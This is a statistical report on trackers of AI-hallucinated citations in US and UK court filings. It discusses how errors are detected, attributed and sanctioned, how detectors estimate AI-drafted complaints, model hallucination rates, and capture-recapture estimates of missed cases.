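Nobody can calculate an error rate for a particular model from this column. ChatGPT or another GPT model appears in about 57 of the 587 entries and Claude in 14, but that doesn't mean ChatGPT invents cases four times as often. Anywhere from none to all of the 466 entries without a named tool could involve ChatGPT, so its share of the entries is somewhere between 10% and 89%. For Claude the range is 2% to 82%. Even a complete column would supply only the numerator of an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings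 lawyers drafted with each tool.

"ChatGPT" in the tool column could also mean any of many models, whose error rates can differ widely. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had been the free default in ChatGPT at different times, and looked up all the citations, more than 8,000. About 25% were false for the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.2% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024 and 6.6% for GPT-5.1 from late 2025. The researchers could calculate these rates because they knew how many citations each model had written.

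The column lists only the tools people were willing to name. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a February 2026 case before the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, the lawyer named the legal research products Casetext and vLex among her sources. The judges did not determine which source had produced the errors. Lawyers may well find it less embarrassing to name a professional research service than a free chatbot. If so, the column exaggerates the role of the legal products.

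The "Implied" label gives some evidence about concealment. In 55% of the entries involving American lawyers, nobody had admitted to using AI even though a court had found or suspected hallucinated material. But some of those lawyers may not have used AI, and some judges may never have asked.

### From a false citation to an entry

Charlotin can list a false citation only after someone checks it, a judge learns of it and writes about it, the decision connects it to AI, and Charlotin or one of his correspondents finds the decision. *Lnu v. Blanche*, an asylum case in another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, barely made it through each stage.

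The opening brief cited two cases that don't exist, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", and attributed quotations to two real opinions that don't contain them. The government's lawyers did not mention the invented cases in their answer. Both sides then asked the court to decide without oral argument, and the court refused. While preparing for the argument, William Rounds, one of the asylum seekers' lawyers, noticed the two citations. His colleague Mike Sethi, who had signed the brief, filed a motion in which he called them "typographical errors" and offered two real cases with similar names, neither of which supported the points in the brief.

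At the hearing, the judges asked about AI. Rounds said three times that nobody had used it, then conceded that the person who wrote the brief might have. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Lnu v. Blanche* order of June 3, 2026, the two lawyers later accepted that AI had probably caused the false citations. The brief's writer had no law license, and no licensed lawyer had read the cases it cited. If the court had agreed to skip the hearing, Rounds would not have prepared for it, and the two citations might have gone unnoticed in a case that his clients won.

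Opponents vary in how thoroughly they check citations. Boies Schiller Flexner caught the errors in Sullivan & Cromwell's motion, but that was one large firm checking another in a big bankruptcy. People without lawyers can rarely do the same because, as Liu and colleagues point out, they have no access to commercial legal databases. Some filings have no opponent. And a lawyer who does spot a false citation may answer the argument without raising the error, especially if the case is about to settle.

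If the opponent says nothing, detection depends on the habits of each judge's office. According to *Bryan Garner on the discipline of getting caught*, Guido Calabresi, a federal appeals judge in New York, has his clerks check the citations in every brief before he reads the arguments. Liu and colleagues cite several courts that say clerks and judges are badly placed to do this work.

Whether an error is recorded depends as much on its type as on who looks for it. Anyone with a legal database can discover that a case doesn't exist, but discovering that a real case doesn't support an argument requires reading it. The Ninth Circuit warns that lawyers and judges are more likely to miss this second kind of error. Consistent with this, Burton found an invented case or citation in 91% of 342 American entries up to October 2025, and more than half of those also contained false quotations or misrepresented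 cases. Misrepresentations seem to be recorded mostly when an invented case in the same brief draws attention to it.

This could also explain the falling count. If newer models invent fewer cases but still misstate real ones, briefs written with them will less often contain the error that used to expose AI use, and the number of entries will fall faster than the number of flawed filings. Such misstatements are common. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 933 of 2,203 tracked matters involved a real authority that didn't support the point it was cited for.

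A judge who learns of a false citation doesn't have to write about it. After the Ninth Circuit ordered Sethi to explain himself, he filed a notice in another pending appeal that listed two invented citations as "errors" and supplied real ones. If a court accepted such a notice without comment, a tracker would have nothing to find. Other judges write very little. In *Lichfield v. Kubler*, decided in July 2026, the Tenth Circuit addressed the matter in the last paragraph of its opinion. The lawyers had filed a correction the day after the judges questioned them at oral argument. Charlotin has to decide whether one paragraph is more than a passing reference.

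Charlotin's rules for inclusion also require the judge to mention AI, which judges often have no legal reason to do. The Ninth Circuit says that whether anyone at the firm used AI is "ultimately irrelevant" to discipline, except for the duty to be honest with the court. A lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing a false citation, wherever it came from, so judges can punish the lawyer without investigating the cause.

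Finally, someone has to find the decision. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). The Bureau's criteria were broader than Charlotin's, and one of its cases involved a police officer who had asked Microsoft's Copilot to write a "tear-jerking" victim statement that would secure the highest sentence. Matthew Lee's separate British tracker grew from 76 entries on September 3, 2026 (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) to 100 on October 28. Part of that growth could reflect how much he searched in those eight weeks.

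A filing that passes one of these stages is more likely to pass the others. In the Nebraska Supreme Court's *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal decided in 2026, the wife's side noticed the false citations, blamed AI and asked the court to strike the husband's brief. A motion like that alerts the judge to the problem, requires a ruling and raises the question of AI, while a lawyer's quiet correction does none of these. Someone who multiplies the average pass rates for each stage across all filings will therefore overestimate how many cases are missing.

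### What a denial costs

Courts now punish people for hiding the source of an error as well as for the error itself. The Ninth Circuit fined Sethi and Rounds $2,500 each and suspended them from practice before it for six months. It said it might have imposed lighter sanctions if they had disclosed the AI use and apologized in their first motion. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit also imposed a $2,500 penalty and said it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming.

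The lawyer in *Prososki* told the Nebraska judges that he had not used AI, then admitted days later that he had. The court suspended him indefinitely while disciplinary proceedings continued, according to VinciWorks' *When AI lies*. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026, Ohio's highest court indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had been dishonest about four invented cases. It is hard to tell how much the dishonesty contributed to her suspension, because she had also neglected clients and owed more than $647,000 in judgments.

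The Ninth Circuit tells lawyers that "there is no upside to denying the use of generative AI", which is true once judges are questioning them. A lawyer who finds an invented case in an old brief before anyone else notices it may have reason to stay silent. If the penalty after exposure is four times the penalty for owning up, silence carries the lower expected penalty as long as the chance of exposure is below 25%. Harsher penalties for dishonesty lower that threshold, but a lawyer who owns up still faces a penalty.

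Punishing dishonesty should therefore improve attribution more than detection. Lawyers who are caught will admit AI use more often, which will move some entries from "Implied" to "Unidentified" or to a named tool, and add some cases in which the judge would otherwise not have mentioned AI. Errors that no one has noticed will mostly stay hidden. Garner makes a similar point about whether lawyers will keep checking their citations, comparing sanctions to speed cameras, which make drivers careful only as long as the cameras keep catching people.

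### Rules about citations and rules about AI

Some courts have changed their rules for everyone who files. In late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules to require filers to verify in each filing that the authorities cited "exist and are accurately cited", as quoted by UNC Law Library. Demir describes two similar proposals. In Texas, signing a filing would count as stating that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. The State Bar of California would amend its rule on honesty toward courts to include a duty to verify authorities.

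As described, these rules concern whether a citation is accurate, not how someone produced it. They give lawyers less reason to hide AI use, since a careful lawyer who drafts with AI breaks no rule and has nothing to declare. If judges can punish a false verification without knowing where the citation came from, they also have less reason to ask about AI. Fewer decisions will then mention AI, and trackers will record fewer cases even if the number of false citations doesn't change. The rules could also lower the count by making lawyers check their citations more, so a fall in Florida's entries after the amendment wouldn't show that the rule had reduced false citations.

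According to a list of court rules by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the federal court in Nebraska has required a certificate with every brief since December 2024. It must state either that no generative AI was used in drafting or that a human signatory verified all the generated text. If lawyers filled out the certificates honestly, the court could count all AI-assisted briefs, including the good ones, which no tracker has done. But a lawyer who used AI might falsely certify that they hadn't, and would then have more to lose by admitting it later.

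The Fifth Circuit considered but rejected a certificate of AI use for its whole region. The Ninth Circuit does not regulate how lawyers produce their filings, but it imposed a strict version of the certificate on Sethi's firm. For two years, every lawyer there must state in each filing, under penalty of perjury, whether anyone used AI and, if so, which tool. If the lawyers comply, this will produce a complete record of AI use for a single immigration practice.

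### Who appears in the trackers

Pfefferkorn's 114 cases date from June 2023 to October 2025. They involved 129 firms and government offices, since some cases had more than one. Half were lawyers working alone, and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. The errors came from the plaintiff's side in 64 cases, the defendant's in 35, and neither in 15. She concludes that the typical case involves a solo or small practice that uses ChatGPT on behalf of a plaintiff.

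That describes the people who got caught. It doesn't show that small firms make more errors per filing, because a group's entries also depend on how many AI-assisted filings it submits and how often its errors are recorded. Firms with 25 or fewer lawyers appear 116 times in Pfefferkorn's data and larger private firms 11 times, a ratio of about ten to one. If small firms submitted five times as many AI-assisted filings and their errors were twice as likely to be recorded, the two groups would have about the same error rate.

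The chance of being caught probably differs among lawyers. Many plaintiffs' lawyers work for a share of the winnings, so checking the other side's citations earns them nothing directly, while defense lawyers often bill by the hour. That alone could explain part of the gap between plaintiffs and defendants. Large firms may have lower error rates because they have staff who check citations, although that check failed at Sullivan & Cromwell. They also tend to face other large firms, which are good at finding mistakes.

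Being caught once also makes a lawyer more likely to be caught again. Five lawyers were involved in more than one of Pfefferkorn's cases, and one of them in four within 30 days. Together they account for about a tenth of her sample. After finding the errors in *Lnu*, the Ninth Circuit examined other briefs by Sethi, a check most lawyers never face, and found five more citations to nonexistent cases in two pending appeals.

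People without lawyers, known as pro se litigants, make up the majority in both countries' lists.

| Entries | Date | Pro se | Lawyers | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin, United States (Pfefferkorn's count) | October 2025 | 160 | 114 | Not counted |
| Charlotin, United States (Vaquill's count) | October 2026 | 885 | 587 | About 20 |
| Lee, United Kingdom | October 2026 | 64 | 18 | 18 |

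The American entries multiplied more than fivefold in a year, while the split between pro se litigants and lawyers stayed at about 60 to 40. The larger pro se share may show, as many people believe, that amateurs are worse at using AI. Liu and colleagues note that pro se litigants often don't know that AI can invent cases, so a higher share of their AI-assisted filings probably contain uncaught errors. But nobody knows how many such filings they submit, and judges may examine their work more closely. A British judge quoted by Lee urged "extreme caution" when a person without a lawyer appears to cite earlier cases.

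The mix of courts also affects the split. Employment Tribunals and the First-tier Tribunal, where many people appear without a lawyer, supply 45 of Lee's 100 entries. His pro se category also includes lawyers who represented themselves and companies without a lawyer. Lee warns that his figures do not establish how error rates compare between groups.

### Errors wrongly blamed on AI

Trackers also contain cases that may have nothing to do with AI, as Lee warns about his own list. He asks readers to distinguish a judge's finding from an admission, an allegation or a possibility the judge raised. Several entries may come from the same judgment, so the number of cases could be below 100 even if AI caused every error.

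*State v. Smith* shows how a case in which AI use is uncertain becomes a recorded AI failure. In its decision of December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a brief for a criminal appeal. The lawyer admitted that she hadn't checked enough and couldn't explain where the citations came from, but said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" the section containing them. The court removed the citations and the arguments that relied on them, referred her to its disciplinary counsel, and made no finding about the cause.

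*THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that a tracker run by Axis Intelligence nevertheless listed the case among 48 AI incidents and named "generative artificial intelligence" as the system involved. The entry reported the lawyer's denial accurately. But Axis's published rules exclude judgments that identify false citations without establishing where they came from, so the tracker should not have included the case.

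It may still have been an AI error. The lawyer in *Prososki* had also denied AI use to the same court, and later admitted it. Her statement also does not rule out an AI error, because someone can write every sentence of a brief unaided and still take a citation from an AI answer at the top of a search page, as the English prosecutor seems to have done in 2026.

When a filing cites an invented case, it is usually reasonable to assume that AI produced it. People invented citations before chatbots existed, but Liu and colleagues, who point to a 2009 order that discusses an invented citation, describe such fabrications as rare. In the earlier example of a million filings, 2,000 of the 100,000 AI-assisted ones are flawed. If each of those 2,000 contains an invented case, and one in 10,000 of the other 900,000 filings also does, that adds 90 filings in which a person invented the case. About 96%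 of all filings with an invented case would then be AI-assisted.

The same assumption works badly for misrepresented cases, because lawyers have always overstated what cases decided. If 2% of 100,000 AI-assisted filings and 1% of 900,000 others misstate a case, that makes 2,000 filings with AI and 9,000 without it, so blaming AI would be wrong more than four times in five. Liu and colleagues' AI checker found several citation errors in briefs written before such models existed. The Ninth Circuit also accepts that some AI inaccuracies are hard to distinguish from poor legal reasoning. If invented cases become less common and misrepresentations make up more of the entries, attributing errors to AI will become less reliable.

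Wrong attribution can inflate the count by only a limited amount. Even if every "Implied" entry for an American lawyer were a human mistake, the total would fall from 587 to 266. The number of missing cases has no comparable limit, because the database has no information about filings that nobody checked.

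## How many court filings use AI, and what the recorded count can say

Few people say in a court filing that they used AI, so researchers have used software on samples of court documents to estimate how many contain AI text. Based on one random sample, an estimated 18% of federal complaints in early 2026 contained AI text, up from almost none before ChatGPT. The share of filings that involved AI in some way is probably higher.

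### AI text in complaints

In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) sampled 200 federal complaints, the documents that open civil lawsuits, for each year from 2019 to 2026. They chose each one by picking a random day, then a random case from that day. They removed the header that the court system adds and ran the rest through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. They counted a complaint as a hit if Pangram put the probability of AI text above zero.

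| Year filed | Flagged | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2022 | 1 of 800 | 0.1% | 0.0% to 0.7% |
| 2023 | 2 of 200 | 1.0% | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| 2024 | 7 of 200 | 3.5% | 1.7% to 7.0% |
| 2025 | 21 of 200 | 10.5% | 7.0% to 15.5% |
| Early 2026 | 36 of 200 | 18.0% | 13.3% to 23.9% |

The complaints came from a public archive that relies on lawyers, journalists and researchers to upload documents, so complaints filed by people without lawyers are underrepresented. If those people use AI more than lawyers do, the true share is above 18%.

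Even the 2025 figure implies far more AI use than the trackers might suggest. In fiscal year 2025, people without lawyers were involved in 41,490 federal civil cases (excluding prisoners' cases), or 16.8% of a total of about 247,000. If 10.5% of the 247,000 cases began with a complaint containing AI text, there were about 26,000 such complaints that year. Charlotin's database had 1,492 American entries in October 2026, from all years and all kinds of court. The 26,000 also excludes later motions and briefs, where most citations to earlier cases appear.

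In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson studied only complaints by people without lawyers and built a measure of AI prose instead of using a commercial detector. The measure combines three signs: sentences of similar length, words that language models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some people wrote like that before ChatGPT, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the share of pre-ChatGPT complaints that the measure flagged. In a sample of 12,842 complaints from two broad categories of case, the flagged share rose by 13.9 percentage points among freely drafted complaints, but by only 4.3 points among those on the courts' standard forms, which leave less room for AI prose. With stricter and looser cutoffs, the rise among freely drafted complaints ranged from 10.3 to 15.4 points.

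That increase is not the AI share itself. The measure is an imperfect checker, and before ChatGPT everything it flagged was a false positive. Subtracting that baseline leaves

increase = AI share × (sensitivity − false positive rate)

If the measure flags half of AI-drafted complaints and 5% of the others, an increase of 13.9 points means that about 31% of complaints were AI-drafted. Nobody has measured what share of AI-drafted complaints it flags, so the 31% is only an illustration. The increase could also overstate AI drafting. If people have started to write more like chatbots, the false positive rate has risen since 2022, and some of the 13.9 points comes from complaints drafted without AI.

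Cohen-Sasson reports that the flagged share rose in step with ChatGPT's weekly users. This is weak evidence of AI use, because almost anything that grew from 2023 to 2025 would show the same pattern. The overlap between the three signs is a better test, because they should appear in the same complaints if one tool produces all of them. All three appeared together 1.3 times as often as chance would predict before ChatGPT, and 2.6 times as often afterwards.

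State court filings may contain more AI text than federal ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California. The researchers also found that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. A detector's raw figure is therefore of little use until the detector has been calibrated on legal text.

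The researchers calibrated their method with filings from Charlotin's database, in which AI use is nearly certain, and estimated how many other filings resemble those more than they resemble filings from before ChatGPT. The estimate therefore depends on users whose mistakes were discovered. If a lawyer rewrites an AI draft line by line, the text may look nothing like those filings, and the method would then miss it. The researchers describe their estimates as conservative, which seems right.

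### Georgetown's objections

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticizes Shah and Levy's detector, Pangram, and their explanation for the growing number of people who sue without a lawyer. It calls Pangram a black box and points out that the accuracy test Shah and Levy cited did not include legal text. It also says that AI detectors often mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for AI output, and that in one study paraphrasing cut detection accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%.

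The near-zero rate before 2023 removes most of the concern about false positives. The 800 early complaints are the kind of text missing from the accuracy test, and non-native speakers filed complaints in those years too. With a false positive rate of 0.7%, the top of the interval, Pangram would wrongly flag one or two complaints in 200, but it flagged 36. The early years are a poor guide to later false positives only if the filers or their writing changed a lot after 2022. That could have happened, but Georgetown overstates how much could have changed by describing all 1,600 documents as coming from people without lawyers. The sample included lawyers' complaints and was skewed toward them.

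The objection about paraphrasing is a good one, but if it holds, 18% is too low. Stanford HAI reports that Pangram either failed to detect AI in court filings or needed extensive tuning. If 30% of complaints contained AI text, a detector that caught 60% of them and raised almost no false alarms would flag about 18% of all complaints.

Georgetown's argument about causes is stronger. The share of federal civil cases with a self-represented party rose from its usual level of about 11% to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. Georgetown suggests that much of the rise could be explained by household debt and by federal agencies pulling back from suing on people's behalf. Shah and Levy say they can't identify a causal effect, yet they call the increase "technology-driven" in their conclusion. Cohen-Sasson's data are some evidence against hardship as the main cause, because the share of self-represented plaintiffs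 with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%.

The denominator includes every AI-assisted filing, whether or not AI was the reason for the lawsuit. Someone who sued because of debt and had ChatGPT write the complaint adds one filing, and so does someone who would never have sued without ChatGPT.

### AI use that leaves no AI text

No detector can find AI use that left no trace in the wording. Demir mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which the writer of several filings admitted taking legal propositions from an AI tool on Westlaw, a commercial legal database, without confirming them. If the writer wrote every sentence personally, those filings would look entirely human.

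Detectors also count filings that could never end up in a list of invented citations. For example, a plaintiff may have AI tidy up the story of a dispute in a complaint that cites no cases. The best denominator for such a list would be the number of filings whose citations came from AI, which neither detectors nor surveys measure.

Surveys suggest that a lot of AI use isn't visible in the text. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a poll in which 96% of summer associates, law students who work at a firm for the summer, said they used AI on the job, up from 80% a year earlier. Law students aren't typical filers, and people who use AI at work don't necessarily use it on every document, but 96% is far higher than 18%.

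### How often models invent cases

To forecast errors, we need to know both the number of AI-assisted filings and how often the models get citations wrong. For American case law, the most direct evidence on the error rate is an experiment by Liu and colleagues at Princeton. They collected real filings that contained AI hallucinations and reconstructed prompts that could have produced them. In one prompt, they supplied the facts, asked for an objection to a ruling that denied someone a fee waiver, and told the model to cite relevant cases.

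They looked up the models' citations in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free archive. A citation counted as false if the case didn't exist, or if the name belonged to one case and the volume and page number to another. A citation to a real case counted as correct even if the case didn't support the argument, so the results understate the errors that matter to a judge.

The share of false citations fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, an increase unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). Newer models also cited more cases per document, and the cases were less well known, which makes them harder for a reader to check. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had more than 500 citations, compared with 105 for one GPT-4o model.

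These rates may not match everyday use. The prompts came from filings that had already gone wrong, so they may be unusually likely to produce inventions. Liu and colleagues also don't mention web search in their account of the experiment, and a model that can look cases up should invent fewer of them. But the prompts were clear and well organized, and *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) suggests that people without lawyers, who often describe their problems in vague or mistaken terms, may get more inventions.

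The choice of reference database can matter more than any of this. In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026), the measured rate of false citations on identical text fell from 15–21% to 0.1–1.1% after the researchers rebuilt their database from the same source ten weeks later. Liu and colleagues avoid much of this problem by using Westlaw. When they collected briefs from before ChatGPT for another test, about a tenth of the citations were missing from CourtListener, so a check against CourtListener alone would have counted those citations as invented.

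GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, and the best models have improved a great deal since. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on questions based on Thai court decisions and checked whether the sections of law the models cited exist. Without a search tool, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of 6,157 citations, Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2%. The worst model, a small open-weight one, invented 53%. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models had invention rates at or near zero. Some small models rarely or never used the tool and kept inventing sections.

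Thai statutes are an easier test than American case law in one respect. A model that guesses "section 40" of a law with 100 sections has cited a real section, while a guessed volume and page number will usually point to the wrong case or to none. Claude Fable 5.1's result on Thai statutes therefore doesn't show that it invents no American cases. The differences between models are more informative, because all 33 took the same test. Whether a filing contains an invented authority now depends heavily on which model the filer used, and the people tracking these filings often don't know which one it was.

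Search is also less effective at preventing citations that are real but wrong. Demir cites an earlier evaluation in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, even though they retrieve real documents before answering. These rates are per query, so they can't be compared with Princeton's rates per citation.

### "Extraordinarily rare", or the tip of an iceberg

*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, a page by Clio, which sells AI tools to lawyers, calls hallucinations "extraordinarily rare" as a share of all filings. It divides about 955 known American hallucination cases by the roughly 40 million court cases filed in the United States since January 2023, and gets one in 41,000, or about 0.002%.

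As Clio admits, the figure is too low for AI-assisted filings, because the 955 includes only errors that someone caught and the 40 million includes filings made without AI. The 40 million presumably also includes many traffic and debt cases in which nobody filed a brief citing earlier decisions.

The opposite reading treats the 955 as the tip of an iceberg, and the Princeton rates seem to support it. If each citation has a 6.57% chance of being false and the errors are independent, the chance that a draft with ten citations contains at least one is

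1 − (1 − 0.0657)¹⁰ ≈ 49%

The 49% estimate depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. At the same average error rate, as few as 6.6% of drafts could contain false citations if the errors cluster in a few drafts, and as many as 66% could if the errors are spread as thinly as possible. The choice of model matters even more. With independent errors, the estimate falls to 12% at the best GPT-4o rate and to 2% at an error rate of 0.2% per citation.

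Clio estimates that the 40 million cases contain about 200 million filings. If 1% of these, or 2 million, began as AI drafts with ten case citations each, at GPT-5.1's error rate, about 986,000 drafts would have contained an invented case. The 955 known cases are roughly one in a thousand of those. Users may have corrected the rest before filing, or the errors may have reached a court and gone unnoticed, unattributed to AI or unrecorded.

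| Flawed drafts that users file uncorrected | Flawed filings | Surviving error rate | Flawed filings that get recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 986 | 0.05% | 97% |
| 1% | 9,860 | 0.5% | 9.7% |
| 10% | 98,600 | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 493,000 | 25% | 0.2% |

The assumptions in every row yield 955 known cases. The top row, which is close to Clio's view, is almost certainly wrong, since Charlotin has kept finding older cases that his list had missed. The bottom row implies a very large number of undetected cases. This is hard to believe, because lawyers who read the cases cited against them would constantly find invented ones, but these figures don't rule it out.

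Both readings can also be right at once. In the second row, 199 of every 200 AI-assisted filings contain no invented case, but the trackers miss nine in ten of the filings that contain one.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. If the 2 million drafts came from a model that invents only 0.2% of its citations, about 40,000 drafts would contain an invented citation, and the known cases would be one in 41 of those drafts instead of one in a thousand. The models actually used since 2023 ranged from GPT-3.5 to tools with search, and nobody knows the proportions.

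### What the trend in recorded cases can show

The number of newly recorded cases is a product of four things:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × surviving error rate × share noticed × share attributed to AI and recorded

Only the growth in AI use has been measured directly. The share of complaints flagged by Pangram, an AI-text detector, rose by a factor of about 1.7 between 2025 and early 2026. With 200 complaints a year, the 95% interval for that factor runs from 1.04 to 2.8, so AI use may have barely grown or nearly tripled. Cases with a self-represented party also produced more documents, averaging 23.3 docket entries in their first 180 days in mid-2025, compared with 16.9 before ChatGPT.

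People disagree about whether the count is going up, but their claims are compatible, since 2026 can have more cases than any earlier year even if the number falls each quarter. Demir says the cases keep growing, and notes that 1,264 of the 2,203 in Charlotin's database in October 2026 were from that year. Liu and colleagues plot a cumulative total, which can't go down. Robert gives quarterly figures, which fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third.

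The 19% fall between the first and third quarters understates the change in the other factors, because AI use was probably growing. If it grew by a factor of 1.7 a year, it rose by about 31% over those two quarters, and the other three factors together must have fallen by about 38% (0.81 / 1.31 = 0.62). If late additions bring the third quarter level with the first, the fall in those three factors shrinks to 24%.

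Charlotin's explanation, that models and tools have improved, fits the Thai results, but the improvement would have to be in older models. His database lists court decisions, which can come months after the filing, so many decisions from the summer of 2026 concern documents that people wrote in the spring or earlier. If the newest models invent almost nothing, much of their effect on the count is still to come. The size of that effect will depend on what free chatbots offer, because people without lawyers account for most of the American entries.

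A change in who uses AI can hide an improvement in the models. Suppose lawyers leave an invented case in 1% of their AI-assisted filings and people without lawyers in 5%, and each group submits half of these filings. The overall rate is 3%. If both groups' rates then fall by a fifth, to 0.8% and 4%, but people without lawyers come to submit three-quarters of the filings, the overall rate rises to 3.2%. Something similar may be happening in the federal courts, where the annual number of cases with a self-represented party is almost double its average before ChatGPT, while the number with lawyers on both sides has stayed roughly flat.

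Detection may also have improved during 2026, because lawyers and clerks now have software that looks up citations automatically. If so, the count understates how much the surviving error rate fell.

Recent quarters are a better guide to how many cases the tracker will add than the fivefold growth of the American list in the year to October 2026. Charlotin would add about 1,500 cases in a year at the third quarter's pace, or about 800 at the fourth quarter's pace so far (117 cases by November 23). The lower figure is probably too low, because he has had the least time to find the newest decisions.

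## Estimating missed court cases from overlapping lists

Charlotin keeps finding older decisions, so his database is always missing some. Two legal publishers also flag decisions of this kind, and statisticians can use the overlap between two such lists to estimate how many decisions both have missed. This method, called capture-recapture, might give a rough count of court decisions that discuss invented citations, but not of filings with invented citations that nobody noticed.

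### From fish to court decisions

Suppose a biologist nets 100 fish from a pond, tags them and puts them back. A week later she nets 80 fish, and 20 of them have tags. If the tagged fish have mixed evenly with the others, about a quarter of the fish in the pond have tags, so the pond holds about 400. A smaller overlap between two catches suggests a larger population, as Berenberg and Bagrow (2018) explain in *Inferring the size of the causal universe*.

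Let n1 be the size of the first catch, n2 the size of the second, and m the number of fish in both. The tagged share of the second catch, m/n2, should be close to the tagged share of the whole pond, n1/N. Solving for N gives

N = n1 × n2 / m

This formula is biased when the counts are small, and it gives no answer if the catches have no fish in common. Chapman's correction adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end:

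N = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

If two lists contain 20 and 15 cases and share two, the simple formula gives 150 and Chapman's gives 111. If they share three, the estimates fall to 100 and 83. When lists share hundreds of cases, the two formulas give almost the same answer.

### Three lists of American decisions

The two publishers, Westlaw and Lexis, run commercial legal databases and put a notice on decisions that discuss invented citations. In early June 2026, a librarian writing for UNC Law Library counted the decisions with each publisher's notice and compared the totals with Charlotin's.

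| List | Federal | State or territorial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin, United States | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

Nobody has published the overlap between these lists, so any estimate from them is hypothetical. If the Charlotin and Lexis lists shared 700 decisions, the estimated total would be 1,058 × 889 / 700, or about 1,344. Together the lists would contain 1,247 different decisions, so both would have missed about 97. If they shared 800 decisions, the estimated total would be about 1,176, and both would have missed about 29.

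The usual 95% interval around the first estimate is just 27 decisions either way. It accounts only for chance in which decisions each list included, not for entries copied between lists or differences in what each list counts.

These lists count slightly different things. Westlaw and Lexis attach their notices to documents, so three orders in one lawsuit can have three notices. Charlotin often gives a second ruling in the same dispute its own entry, marked "(2)". But one of his entries covers two Florida lawsuits, and another describes both an order that imposed sanctions and the later ruling that reversed them.

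The publishers' notices also differ. Westlaw's says that AI tools probably generated the citations. The notice that Lexis was introducing in June warns that citations "may be invalid" and doesn't mention AI, so it could also cover citations invented without AI. The librarian's Lexis count relied on an older warning because the new one wasn't yet searchable. Westlaw had recently changed its wording too, which the librarian discovered when an automatic alert for new cases stopped working.

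Before applying the formula, someone would have to split all the lists into single decisions, match them by docket number and date, and remove decisions that only one list's rules allow. Charlotin, for example, excludes decisions that mention AI only in passing. If Lexis flags such a decision, the formula counts it as one that Charlotin missed, which makes N too high. The same problem would affect a comparison of his British entries with Lee's tracker, which also includes suspected and disputed cases.

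### What the estimate would count

All three lists draw on written court decisions, so N estimates the number of such decisions. In the earlier example, 2,000 AI-assisted filings contained an AI error, someone attributed the error to AI in 250 of them, and a tracker recorded 100 of those 250. Suppose a second tracker independently recorded 150 of the same 250, and the two lists shared 60. The formula gives 100 × 150 / 60 = 250, the number of filings whose errors someone attributed to AI.

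Nobody checked the other 1,750 flawed filings, so they had no chance of entering either list. The values of n1, n2 and m would be the same if there were 20,000 flawed filings instead of 2,000. A better formula or a longer list of decisions can't fix this.

Even some written decisions are nearly impossible to find. The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025) describes the results of a Westlaw search as "likely just the tip of the iceberg". Most American court cases are in state trial courts, and opinions from those courts rarely reach Westlaw.

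Charlotin can still list an unpublished opinion if someone sends it to him. Suppose he finds unpublished opinions a tenth as often as published ones, and Lexis never has them. His few unpublished entries then raise n1 without raising m, so N includes about a tenth of all unpublished opinions and falls between the number of published decisions and the number of all decisions.

### When the lists are not independent

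The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a decision more likely to be on the other. That assumption fails if one list is a source for the other. Of the 29 entries dated January 15 to 22, 2026, in an earlier version of Charlotin's database, nine credit the same contributor, Jesse Schaefer. If contributors find decisions through Westlaw alerts like the librarian's, some of Charlotin's entries come from Westlaw's list.

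Copying between lists makes the estimate too low. Suppose 2,000 decisions exist and two independently compiled lists each contain 800 of them. The lists should share about 320, which gives the correct estimate of 2,000. If the first list then copies another 200 decisions from the second, it has 1,000 entries and the overlap rises to 520. The estimate falls to 1,538, even though the first list is now more complete.

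For the same reason, the Princeton compilation of more than 1,000 filings can't serve as a second list. Liu and colleagues merged the cases they found with Charlotin's data. Their original list, without his cases, would be more useful here even though it is shorter.

Well-known cases also make the estimate too low. A decision that suspends a lawyer attracts reporters, editors and people who send tips, while a footnote about one false citation may attract nobody. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) mentions the same problem in cancer registries, where death certificates and hospital records are both more likely to include severe cases. New decisions cause a similar bias, because they have had less time to enter any list.

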